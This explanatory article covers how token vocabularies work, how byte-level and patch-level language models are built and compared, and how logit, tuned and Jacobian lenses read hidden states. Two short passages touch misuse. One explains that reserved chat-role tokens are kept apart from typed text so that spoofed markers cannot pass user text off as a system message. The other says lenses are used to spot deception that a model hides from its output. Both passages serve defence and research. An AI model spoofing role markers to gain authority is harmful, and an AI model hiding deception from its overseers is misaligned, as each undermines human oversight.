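# What alignment and interpretability tools lose when language models drop fixed token vocabularies

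## What a fixed vocabulary does inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. For most language models, a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, a list that developers draw up before they train the model. Each token has its own number, input vector and output vector. These models are called subword models because many of their tokens are smaller than a word.

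Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend. Both have built tools that rely on the token list. Some newer models have no such list and instead process text as bytes, the small numbers computers use to store it. Whether a tool still works on these models depends on how it uses the vocabulary, which is easiest to see by following one sentence through an ordinary subword model.

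### From text to tokens

Computers store most text in UTF-8, which encodes each character as one to four bytes. English letters, digits and common punctuation marks take one byte each. Most other characters take more; é takes two, most Chinese characters take three, and most emoji take four. Because a byte has 256 possible values, text in any script can be written as a sequence of at most 256 different symbols. Many tokenizers keep all 256 in their vocabulary as a fallback. This lets them handle characters that never occurred in the text used to build the vocabulary (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2026).

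The trouble with bytes is length. The sentence "tiktoken is great!" takes 18 of them. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 Turbo turns it into six tokens, an example from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*:

| Piece | t | ik | token | (space)is | (space)great | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token number | 83 | 1609 | 5963 | 374 | 2294 | 0 |

The tokenizer usually puts a space in the same token as the word after it. "Tiktoken", the name of OpenAI's tokenizer library, is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into three tokens.

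Byte-pair encoding (BPE) determines how text is split into tokens. It began in 1994 as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that translation systems could handle unseen words. It is now the standard method, and *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (Jiang and Gong, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Qwen-3 use it. To build a vocabulary, the algorithm starts from single symbols, counts all adjacent pairs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats the count and merge.

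Sennrich and colleagues give a toy case with a sample of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. A dot marks the end of each word. The algorithm learns four merges, each of a pair that occurs in two of the four words. To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which the algorithm learned them. Here is what happens to "lower", which was not in the sample:

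| Merge | "lower" after the merge |
|---|---|
| (none yet) | l o w e r · |
| r + · | l o w e r· |
| l + o | lo w e r· |
| lo + w | low e r· |
| e + r· | low er· |

The vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, here 11 + 4 = 15. Current tokenizers mostly start from the 256 possible byte values instead of characters and learn far more merges. Jiang and Gong list 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-3.2, 151,643 for Qwen-3 and 262,144 for Gemma-3. Most tokenizers also split the text at spaces before merging, so even a common pair like "New York" cannot become one token.

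### One string, many splits

Because the merges run in a fixed order, BPE gives the same text the same split every time. That split is the text's canonical tokenization. (Not every algorithm is so strict: Unigram, an alternative to BPE, allows several valid splits, as Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, point out.)

The vocabulary permits many splits of a text besides the canonical one. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the letters "the" are canonically token 1169, but they can also be written as "t" plus "he" (83, 258) or "th" plus "e" (400, 68). All three versions look identical on a screen, but the model receives a different input for each. A string of *n* characters can be cut in *n* − 1 places, which gives up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits, and the vocabulary allows those whose pieces are all tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira,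 Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that "Hello, world" still has hundreds of allowed splits.

A token sequence is canonical if turning it back into text and tokenizing that text again produces the same numbers. The canonical split is not always the one a person would pick. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary, because the order of the merges determines the split, regardless of grammar or length.

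A model trained on BPE output is exposed only to canonical splits during training, but it can often process others. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks using random splits finer than the canonical ones. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%, so tolerance for these splits varies considerably between models.

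### From tokens to probabilities

Inside the model, each token number selects a vector from the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, so number 374 selects row 374. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with freely available weights. Each has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors 2,880 numbers long, so its embedding matrix holds about 579 million trained numbers. These models use a newer tokenizer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the token numbers in the example would be different. The token number carries no information about spelling, so a model can only learn about the letters in "token" from the contexts in which that token and related ones appear.

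The selected vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, makes two additions. Its attention part copies information from earlier positions, and its feed-forward part then processes what has accumulated at the position itself:

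$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and the vector stays 2,880 numbers long throughout. Information added by one layer persists unless a later layer cancels it. After some layers, the vector at the position of "is" therefore holds information about "tiktoken" and about what might come next, as well as about "is" itself.

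After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, a step called layer normalization (LN), and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which also has one row per token. The dot product of the rescaled vector and a token's row is that token's score, or logit. Despite its name, the unembedding matrix need not reverse the embedding, because the model uses a token's input vector to represent the token and its output vector to predict it.

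The softmax function then turns the scores $z$ into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. In the example sentence, a well-trained model at the position of "is" should give "great" a fair share of the probability and most other tokens almost none. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a token sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step.

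No power of *e* is exactly zero, so every token sequence gets some probability, including the non-canonical ones. The exact probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. Few people compute that sum, and the experiments in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) suggest that they lose little by skipping it. In those experiments, the canonical sequence was in practice the most likely one, and its probability was very close to that of the text.

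### Four services of the vocabulary

The token list does four separate jobs in this process, and a model can lose one and keep another. The jobs are easy to confuse because one table does them all.

The vocabulary gives the model's outputs readable names. Each score corresponds to a row of the unembedding matrix, and each row to a string, so a high score for row 2294 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's vocabulary means the model predicts "great". Intermediate vectors have the same number of dimensions as the final one, so researchers can score them against the same rows. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) treats the residual stream as a path along which every point maps to a distribution over tokens. Tools that read hidden states as words, such as the logit lens, rely on these names.

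The vocabulary also sets the unit that training and analysis tools count in. Training software computes the loss, the penalty for poor predictions, token by token. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, usually adjusts the probability of each token in the answer. Attention weights link pairs of token positions. Since each position can attend to itself and everything before it, the six tokens of the example give 21 pairs in each attention head, the component that copies information between positions, whereas its 18 bytes would give 171. The same number of tokens can also cover very different amounts of training text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, each on about 100 billion tokens. This was roughly 100 gigabytes of text with a byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma-2's. Attribution methods, which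 trace a prediction, a loss or a reward to particular parts of a text, also rely on tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that these methods generally report one score per token.

Each token also has its own trained row, or vector, in both the embedding and unembedding matrices. In either gpt-oss model, the two matrices contain 1.16 billion numbers in total, about 1% of the larger model and 5.5% of the smaller. With 256 byte values in place of the token list, each matrix would need only 737,280 numbers at the same vector length. Having its own vector lets a token store information directly. If "dogs" is a single token, its vector can represent both the animal and the plural, but if the tokenizer produces "dog" and "s", the layers have to combine them. Elhage and colleagues observe that some knowledge can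 bypass the layers altogether. For example, multiplying the input vector of "Barack" directly by the unembedding matrix can already raise the score of "Obama". However, a token that hardly ever appears in training keeps a barely trained vector. These glitch tokens can make a model behave erratically, and audits that search a vocabulary for them rely on each unit having its own vectors.

Finally, the vocabulary includes reserved tokens that ordinary text should not produce. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence, so it needs these tokens to mark where the developer's instructions stop and the user's message starts. The gpt-oss models have them for the boundaries between messages, and OpenAI trained the models to settle conflicting instructions by role, with system messages ranked first, then developer messages, then user messages.

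Typed text normally can't produce these numbers because the tokenizer stores them separately from its merges. The README for tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, shows reserved tokens in their own table, with 100264 and 100265 assigned to a pair of markers that open and close a message. No sequence of merges leads to either number. If a user types the characters of a marker and the software treats them as plain text, they become a handful of ordinary tokens. The protection depends on how the developer calls the tokenizer, because the same library can convert the typed characters into the real marker if the developer allows it. By default it raises an error when it finds such text because, according to a comment in the source code, of which GeneNetwork hosts a copy, these tokens "can be used to trick a model". Defences that give a system message more authority than a user's text, or that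 stop pasted text from passing as a system message, rely on this separation between markers and typed text.

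## How byte-level and patch-level models are built

A byte-level model takes in the UTF-8 bytes of a text and predicts one byte at a time, so it has 256 possible outputs at each step, while a subword model has 100,000 or more. The simplest designs change little else. Others regroup the bytes into larger units inside the network, which brings back part of what the tokenizer did. These designs differ mainly in how they group the bytes.

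### Flat byte models

In a flat byte model, such as ByT5, MambaByte or EvaByte, every layer runs at every byte position. The network can be the same as in a subword model, apart from having much smaller embedding and unembedding matrices. As Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues note in *Bolmo* (2025), even these models technically have a tokenizer, UTF-8, whose vocabulary is the 256 byte values. But this vocabulary isn't learned from text, and each string has only one byte sequence, so it can't be split in non-canonical ways as it can in a subword model.

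Because a token covers about four bytes on average, a flat byte-level model processes about four times as many positions for the same text. More efficient forms of attention avoid only part of the extra computation, because large models do most of their computation in the feed-forward layers, which run at every position (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, *Byte Latent Transformer*, 2024).

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained flat models with up to 3 billion parameters and found that the standard recipe for subword models did not suit bytes well. They made two main changes. During the first 30% of training, the model averages the vectors of four consecutive bytes and predicts the next four as an unordered set, which exposes it to more text in the same number of steps. They also gave each position extra vectors for the longer strings that end there, a technique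 from the Byte Latent Transformer. In the middle layers of the trained models, attention concentrates on a few positions near the ends of words, so a flat model can learn a kind of grouping that patch models have built in.

### From bytes to patches and back

A patch model has a small local encoder, a large global model and a small local decoder. The encoder and decoder work on bytes, and the global model works on patches, which are runs of consecutive bytes. The global model is also called the backbone, the main network or the latent transformer.

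One such design is the hierarchical autoregressive transformer (HAT), which the German company Aleph Alpha describes in *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026). The company built one of its HAT models from Llama 3.1 8B, a subword model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. In that model, the phrase "Hat on a Llama" goes through seven steps:

1. The local encoder receives 14 bytes, spaces included: 72 for H, 97 for a, 116 for t, 32 for the space, and so on. Each byte selects an input vector, and six small layers add context from nearby earlier bytes.
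2. A rule sets the patch boundaries. Here it produces "Hat", "(space)on", "(space)a" and "(space)Llama".
3. Pooling turns the byte vectors of each patch into one patch vector. HAT does this with cross-attention, in which a trained query vector collects information from the bytes of the patch. Fourteen vectors of 1,024 numbers become four vectors of 4,096 numbers.
4. The global model runs its 32 layers on these four positions. Each attention head compares 10 pairs of positions, where it would compare 105 pairs of bytes. About 97% of the model's parameters are in this part.
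5. The results go back to the byte positions, shifted by one patch. The decoder uses the global output for "Hat" to predict "(space)on", and the output for "(space)on" to predict "(space)a". A start vector stands in for the missing output before the first patch.
6. The local decoder combines these outputs with the byte vectors from the encoder, which reach it directly, and processes them in four small layers.
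7. An output matrix scores every possible next byte. At "H" the correct answer is "a", and at the last "a" of "Llama" it might be "!".

The shift in step 5 keeps the decoder from receiving information about the bytes it is predicting. The patch vector for "(space)on" contains information about all three of its bytes, and without the shift the decoder would receive the matching output while predicting them.

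In symbols, with bytes $x$, boundaries $b$, encoder $E$, global model $G$, decoder $D$ and output matrix $W$:

$$\hat e = E(x), \quad o = G(\mathrm{Pool}(\hat e, b)), \quad \hat z = D(\mathrm{Return}(o), \hat e), \quad P(x_{i+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \hat z_i)$$

The model never applies $W$ directly to the global output $o$. Most of the computation therefore happens in vectors that represent whole patches, and the decoder has to turn these into bytes before there is a readable prediction.

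The patch models H-Net and Bolmo implement these steps differently. Both pool by keeping one byte's vector per patch and discarding the others. Bolmo returns to byte positions by adding the latest patch output to a transformed copy of each byte vector. Both models' encoders and decoders mostly use recurrent layers, which carry a running summary along the bytes instead of comparing pairs of positions.

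When a patch model writes text, the decoder runs once per byte and the global model once per patch. Writing "(space)Llama" takes six runs of the decoder and one of the global model. Longer patches therefore reduce the compute needed to run the model, and the developer can lengthen them without enlarging any table. A subword model generally needs a larger embedding table to use longer tokens. Pagnoni and colleagues point out that raising the average token length from 3.7 bytes in Llama 2 to 4.4 in Llama 3 required an embedding table four times as large.

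### Where one patch ends

The crudest rule cuts the text after a fixed number of bytes, as in MegaByte, an early patch model. With four-byte patches, the example becomes "Hat(space)", "on(space)a", "(space)Lla" and "ma". This rule can split the same word differently depending on where the word starts, and it gives a run of spaces in code as much computation as a dense formula of the same length.

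HAT uses word boundaries instead. Its splitter follows the Unicode standard's guidelines for dividing text into words, which also give sensible units for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Aleph Alpha modified these rules so that a space joins the word after it, punctuation joins the word before it, and "FooBar" becomes "Foo" and "Bar". The model in *From Bytes to Ideas* also starts from words, then pools them into pairs and groups of up to four.

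Word rules ignore how hard the text is to predict. After "Who composed the Magic Flute?", an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, the first letter of the answer is difficult, but once "M" is there, "ozart" is easy. Their Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), developed at Meta, tries to start a new patch at the difficult points. A separate small byte-level model estimates the probability $p_e$ of each possible next byte, and BLT computes the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty:

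$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p_e(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p_e(v \mid x_{<i})$$

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.19 bits if one byte has a 97% chance and another 3%, 2 bits if four bytes are equally likely, and 8 bits if all 256 are. Pagnoni and colleagues tried two rules. One starts a new patch at byte $i$ when the entropy is above a global threshold, the other when it has risen sharply since the previous byte:

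$$H(x_i) > \theta_g \qquad \text{or} \qquad H(x_i) - H(x_{i-1}) > \theta_r$$

In a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends with "George R.R. Martin", the small model's entropy exceeds the global threshold at "G" and again at "e". "G" becomes a patch by itself, and "eorge R.R. Martin" becomes one long patch because everything after "Ge" is predictable. Patch boundaries therefore depend on the small model's uncertainty and may not match units a reader would recognize.

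H-Net has no separate model for boundaries. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, started from the idea that neighbouring vectors should differ most where the context changes. From the encoder outputs $\hat x$, H-Net computes a boundary score at each position $t$:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{(W_q \hat x_t)^\top (W_k \hat x_{t-1})}{\lVert W_q \hat x_t \rVert \, \lVert W_k \hat x_{t-1} \rVert}\right)$$

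The model multiplies the two vectors by the trained matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$, then computes the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, and a similarity of −0.4 gives 0.7. A new patch starts wherever the score is at least 0.5.

A yes-or-no boundary decision is difficult to train because a small change in the matrices usually doesn't change the result. To avoid this, H-Net blends global outputs where a boundary is uncertain, so that the boundary score affects the prediction and training can adjust it. An extra loss term steers the model towards a target patch length. Without any word rules, H-Net ended up with patches of 4.5 to 5 bytes, close to the length of ordinary tokens.

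The global model can also be another H-Net. *From Tokens to Bytes I* (October 2026), from Cartesia, where two of H-Net's designers work, shows a model with two H-Net stages. The first stage divides "The_end_of_tokens" into "The_", "end_", "of_" and "tokens", and the second combines the first three into "The_end_of_".

Bolmo, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, has a predictor that uses one byte of lookahead. The reason lies in how subword tokenizers work. In an example from Minixhofer and colleagues, a tokenizer ends a token after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!", although the text up to that point is the same. A predictor restricted to past bytes can't reproduce this. Bolmo takes over H-Net's formula and moves it by one position, so that the score for ending a patch after byte $t$ compares $\hat e_t$ with $\hat e_{t+1}$:

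$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(W_q \hat e_{t+1},\, W_k \hat e_t)\right)$$

To split "the flowerbed" after "flower", a predictor without lookahead would always have to end a patch there, even in "the flowers", or else wait for the "b" and produce the odd patch "flowerb". Bolmo's predictor sees the next byte, so it can end the patch after "flower" only when a "b" follows. Bolmo's developers trained the predictor to copy the boundaries of the original subword tokenizer, and it soon matched them at more than 99% of positions. Bolmo's patches are therefore nearly the same as the original tokens, at least when the developers don't choose longer ones.

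### How much of the vocabulary is left

Patch models have no complete list of their units, and they could hardly have one. A table with a row for every string of three bytes would need nearly 17 million rows, and patches are often longer than that. The pieces that remain of the vocabulary vary from design to design:

| Model | Input vectors | Output symbols | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model of Wang and colleagues | bytes and hashed strings | 256 | none |
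| BLT | bytes and hashed strings | 256 | entropy from a small model |
| H-Net | bytes | 256 | learned similarity |
| HAT | bytes | 256 | word-splitting rules |
| Bolmo | bytes and old subword tokens | 512 | learned copy of the tokenizer |

The output counts leave out any control symbols.

HAT builds its patch vectors from byte vectors alone. In its developers' example, a subword tokenizer gives "car" the number 7063 and "cars" the number 51808, so the two words start training with unrelated vectors. HAT computes both vectors from bytes, so the words' shared letters can make the vectors similar from the start.

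BLT adds a large store of vectors for short strings. At each position, it takes the last three bytes, the last four, and so on up to eight. At the "n" of "Hat on", these strings are "(space)on", "t(space)on", "at(space)on" and "Hat(space)on", since there are only six bytes so far. A hash function turns each string into a row number in a table $E_n$ of fixed size, and the model adds the selected rows to the byte's own vector $x_i$:

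$$e_i = x_i + \sum_{n=3}^{8} E_n\big[\mathrm{hash}(b_{i-n+1}, \ldots, b_i)\big]$$

BLT then divides the sum by seven, the number of terms. The rows partly serve as token vectors, because frequent strings get trained vectors of their own. However, there are far more possible strings than rows, so unrelated strings can share a row, and we can't label a row with a single string as we can in an embedding matrix. The tables are also large. When Minixhofer and colleagues count their parameters, the BLT model known as "1B" has 4.53 billion in total.

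Bolmo keeps the entire input matrix of the subword model it came from. To each byte's vector it adds the vector of the longest old token that ends at that byte:

$$e_i = T_{\text{byte}}(x_i) + T_{\text{subword}}(\text{longest token ending at } i)$$

This lookup happens at every byte, even where the tokenizer would not have ended a token. Minixhofer and colleagues say that a larger local encoder could perform as well without the old vectors, but would need more compute. They found no workable way to reuse the output matrix, so they dropped it and gave the decoder four layers, compared with the encoder's one. Bolmo can therefore use the input vector for "flower", but it has no trained output row for scoring "flower".

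Bolmo has 512 output symbols because of the lookahead. The next byte is available while Bolmo processes a prompt but not while it generates text, so each byte value has two versions, one plain and one that also ends the patch. This brings back a problem that flat byte models avoid, because the same *n* bytes can now appear as 2ⁿ different output sequences, one for each way of placing the boundary marks.

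### Converting a subword model

Training a byte-level model from scratch is expensive, and Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that this is why byte-level models have fallen behind subword models. Developers of subword models keep improving their data and methods, and few groups can afford to repeat that work for byte-level models. Byteification avoids most of the expense by reusing a trained subword model as the global model. Bolmo 7B started from Olmo 3 7B, whose weights and training data are public.

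In the first stage, the developers froze the global model and trained only the new parts, on 9.8 billion tokens of text (about 43 billion bytes). The aim was to imitate the original model as closely as possible, and the training loss has a term for each part:

- The boundary predictor should end patches where the tokenizer ends tokens.
- The encoder's patch vectors should have the same effect as the old token vectors. The developers ran both through the first four layers of the global model and penalised the distance between the results. This worked much better than comparing the vectors before any layers had run.
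- The decoder should give each patch the probability that the original model gives the corresponding token.

If "(space)on" is one token, the last condition is

$$P(\text{space}) \times P(\text{o}) \times P(\text{n, end of patch}) = P_{\text{subword}}(\text{(space)on})$$

where each byte's probability depends on the text before it. The boundary mark makes this comparison exact. Without it, the bytes on the left would also cover every longer word that begins with "on". A fourth term, the ordinary next-byte loss, lets the decoder begin to learn from the bytes themselves.

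In the second stage, the developers trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens (about 173 billion bytes), keeping only the boundary term and the next-byte loss. The global model can diverge from the original once this stage begins. The first stage improves the result but isn't essential. The later journal version, *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2026), reports that the two stages together used 49.1 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical training budget. It also reports conversions of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B.

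Aleph Alpha converted Llama 3.1 8B and 70B in a similar way, with a much shorter freeze of 2,000 training steps and far more text. The 8B model trained on 154 billion words. It has 7.19 billion parameters, down from 8.03 billion in the original, because its encoder and decoder have far fewer parameters than the two token matrices they replaced.

Byte-level models can also be built by distillation, in which a new, smaller model learns from the predictions of a larger one. Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington converted the token probabilities of Llama 3 8B into byte probabilities and trained byte-level models on those, according to a news report by henry (2026), *Meta新研究*. Developers usually store probabilities for only the most likely tokens, because storing them for all 128,256 tokens at every position takes too much space. A full set of byte probabilities is small enough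 to store. The researchers predict from fitted curves that, with enough training, byte distillation will overtake token distillation and end up 4 percentage points more accurate.

### How they compare with subword models

The answer depends heavily on what a comparison holds equal. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, held the text equal. They trained a patch model and a subword model on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. Both had the same 26-layer main network and about 350 million parameters in total, and they needed nearly the same amount of computation. The measure was bits per byte, the prediction loss in bits divided by the number of bytes, where lower is better:

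| Text | Patch model | Subword model | Subword lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.963 | 0.916 | 5.2% |
| Ordinary text | 0.991 | 0.945 | 4.9% |
| Code | 0.656 | 0.600 | 9.3% |
| Mathematics | 1.102 | 1.039 | 6.1% |

The subword model also answered more factual questions correctly (16.5% against 7.0%), while the patch model did better on a test of character handling (53.7% against 40.0% after equal fine-tuning). These results are weak evidence about large models with better boundaries, because they come from one pair of small models, each trained once, and the patch model used fixed four-byte patches, the crudest boundary rule. The patch model's deficit also more than halved between 2 and 10 billion bytes of training.

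Wang and colleagues compared flat byte models with subword models across a range of sizes. The byte models had lower loss when the two had equal numbers of parameters, but the subword models had lower loss at every budget when computation was equal. A byte model applies its parameters about four times as often to the same text, and this extra computation appears to explain much of its advantage at equal parameter counts. Most of the gap closed when the researchers ran the subword models' layers four times over. The equal-parameter comparison also favours bytes somewhat because only the byte models had the two training aids, which also help subword models, but less. On CUTE, a test of spelling and word manipulation, the 3-billion-parameter byte model scored 99.9% and its subword counterpart 80.8%.

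Patch models are meant to avoid the extra computation that byte-level models need, and their developers report that they do. Pagnoni and colleagues trained patch models of up to 8 billion parameters that matched Llama 3 at equal training computation. They could also cut the computation needed to run the models by up to half, with small losses in quality. Hwang and colleagues found that a one-stage H-Net beat a subword model given the same data and computation, and that a two-stage H-Net matched a subword model twice its size. Cartesia reports savings of up to three to five times for newer one-stage H-Nets. It also reports that a larger two-stage model outperformed an open subword model with 3 billion parameters after training with a tenth of the computation and data.

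Bolmo allows a direct comparison with a strong existing model. The developers also trained Olmo 3 further on Bolmo's data, which separates the effect of bytes from the effect of more training. The scores, in percent, are from Minixhofer and colleagues' journal version:

| Tests | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 7B, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5 | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| Characters | 78.1 | 54.3 | 70.7 |
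| Code, one attempt | 27.6 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| Code, 16 attempts | 56.4 | 49.7 | 47.8 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 | 49.8 |
| Science, multiple choice | 65.5 | 66.3 | 66.1 |

The overall averages are nearly the same. The last column shows that about 16 of the 24 points in Bolmo's lead on character tasks come from the training data, which included exercises in spelling and manipulating words, rather than from reading bytes. The loss in mathematics also comes mostly from the further training. Further training did not improve Olmo 3 on code with 16 attempts, so it does not explain Bolmo's gain there. Bolmo seems to produce more varied answers, though the developers have not tested enough sampling settings to call this a property of byte-level models.

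Byte-level models trained from scratch did worse on the same tests. Aleph Alpha's 7B HAT model averaged 56.5%, BLT 48.9% and EvaByte 45.7%. The models were trained on different data, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of their designs. The gaps are consistent with the developers' explanation that byte-level models have not benefited from improvements in training.

Bolmo is also close to Olmo in speed. When its patches are as long as Olmo's tokens, Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second to Olmo's 150, and it becomes faster than Olmo at about 6.6 bytes per patch. These figures are for one text at a time. Serving many users at once is harder because texts with the same number of patches can have different numbers of bytes. Aleph Alpha had to change its serving software to schedule both patches and bytes and to keep separate memory for each.

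No leading laboratory is known to have given up subword tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on them, and repeated this in the journal version on 7 October 2026. A day later, LMU Munich, one of the universities involved, wrote in its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that byte-level models "have not yet become a viable alternative" in practice.

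## Reading hidden states as words, and why bytes break it

A vocabulary lens takes a vector from the middle of a language model and scores it against the model's output symbols, as though it were the final vector. In a subword model, this gives a ranked list of words and word pieces. Researchers use these lists to follow how a prediction forms and, more recently, to look for signs of deception that don't appear in the model's output. In a byte-level model, the lens gives a ranked list of bytes, which is much harder to interpret.

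### Reading a prediction before it is finished

The logit lens is the simplest of these tools. It skips the remaining layers and sends the vector after layer $\ell$ straight to the last step:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave guesses of roughly the right kind, and later layers refined those guesses. For example, in a passage containing the word "autoregressive", an early guess for what follows "aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive".

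A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same predictions, and the lens would then return gibberish. According to the post, the lens works because each layer only adds to the existing vector and training favours small weights, so the vectors change gradually and mostly keep the same coordinates. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives some vocabulary items too much probability until the very end of the network.

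The tuned lens tries to correct this. It applies a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned offset $b_\ell$, a separate pair for each layer, before the usual last step:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Researchers train each pair on ordinary text to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the procedure.

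A related tool, direct logit attribution, divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives it from the fact that the final vector is a sum of layer outputs. Take two candidate tokens, $a$ and $b$, with unembedding rows $w_a$ and $w_b$. If the final normalization multiplies the vector by trained weights $\Gamma$ and divides it by a scale $r$, the difference between their scores is

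$$z_a - z_b = \sum_c \frac{(w_a - w_b)^\top \Gamma\, c}{r}$$

where $c$ runs over the input vector and the output of every attention and feed-forward part. Each term is one component's contribution. Suppose only three components matter, and they contribute 3, −1 and 0.5 to the difference between "spider" and "ant". The total is 2.5, which makes "spider" about 12 times as probable as "ant", and the first component did most of the work. The division is exact only if $r$ stays at the value it had in that run, because $r$ itself depends on the whole vector.

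### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a lens that looks beyond the next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which tokens a given vector tends to make more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool uses a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final-layer vector when one number of a middle-layer vector changes slightly. The lens averages these matrices:

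$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The average covers every starting position $t$, every position $t'$ from there to the end, and a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one square matrix per layer. If that matrix were the identity, the formula would reduce to the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ gives the direction that, on average, leads the model towards outputting one particular token. Researchers can score a vector against a row, or add or remove the row's direction to see what changes.

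The future positions matter because a model often computes things well before it needs them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, gives the example of a model reading the name "Michael Jordan". At "Jordan" the model already retrieves "basketball", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word. The reviewer concludes that future positions account for most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens, because in Anthropic's comparisons the versions restricted to a single position were only slightly better than the logit lens.

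The tuned lens has the opposite problem. Because it is trained to predict the final output, it tends to show the answer early and omit the step that produced it. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens's top word was "red" from about 38% of the way through the network. The Jacobian lens's top word went from "color" to "Mars" to "red".

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out what the average represents mathematically. Let $f(h)$ be the average final vector over present and future positions. If the middle-layer vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the average Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$:

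$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Assuming that vectors are Gaussian and that networks are linear introduces two errors, and in Qwen3-8B both grew with distance from the output. This may be why Jacobian readouts from the first third of a model are mostly unreadable.

### What the lens found in Claude

Anthropic's clearest examples are questions with an unspoken middle step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout of the middle layers although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5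 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of its readout at successively later layers.

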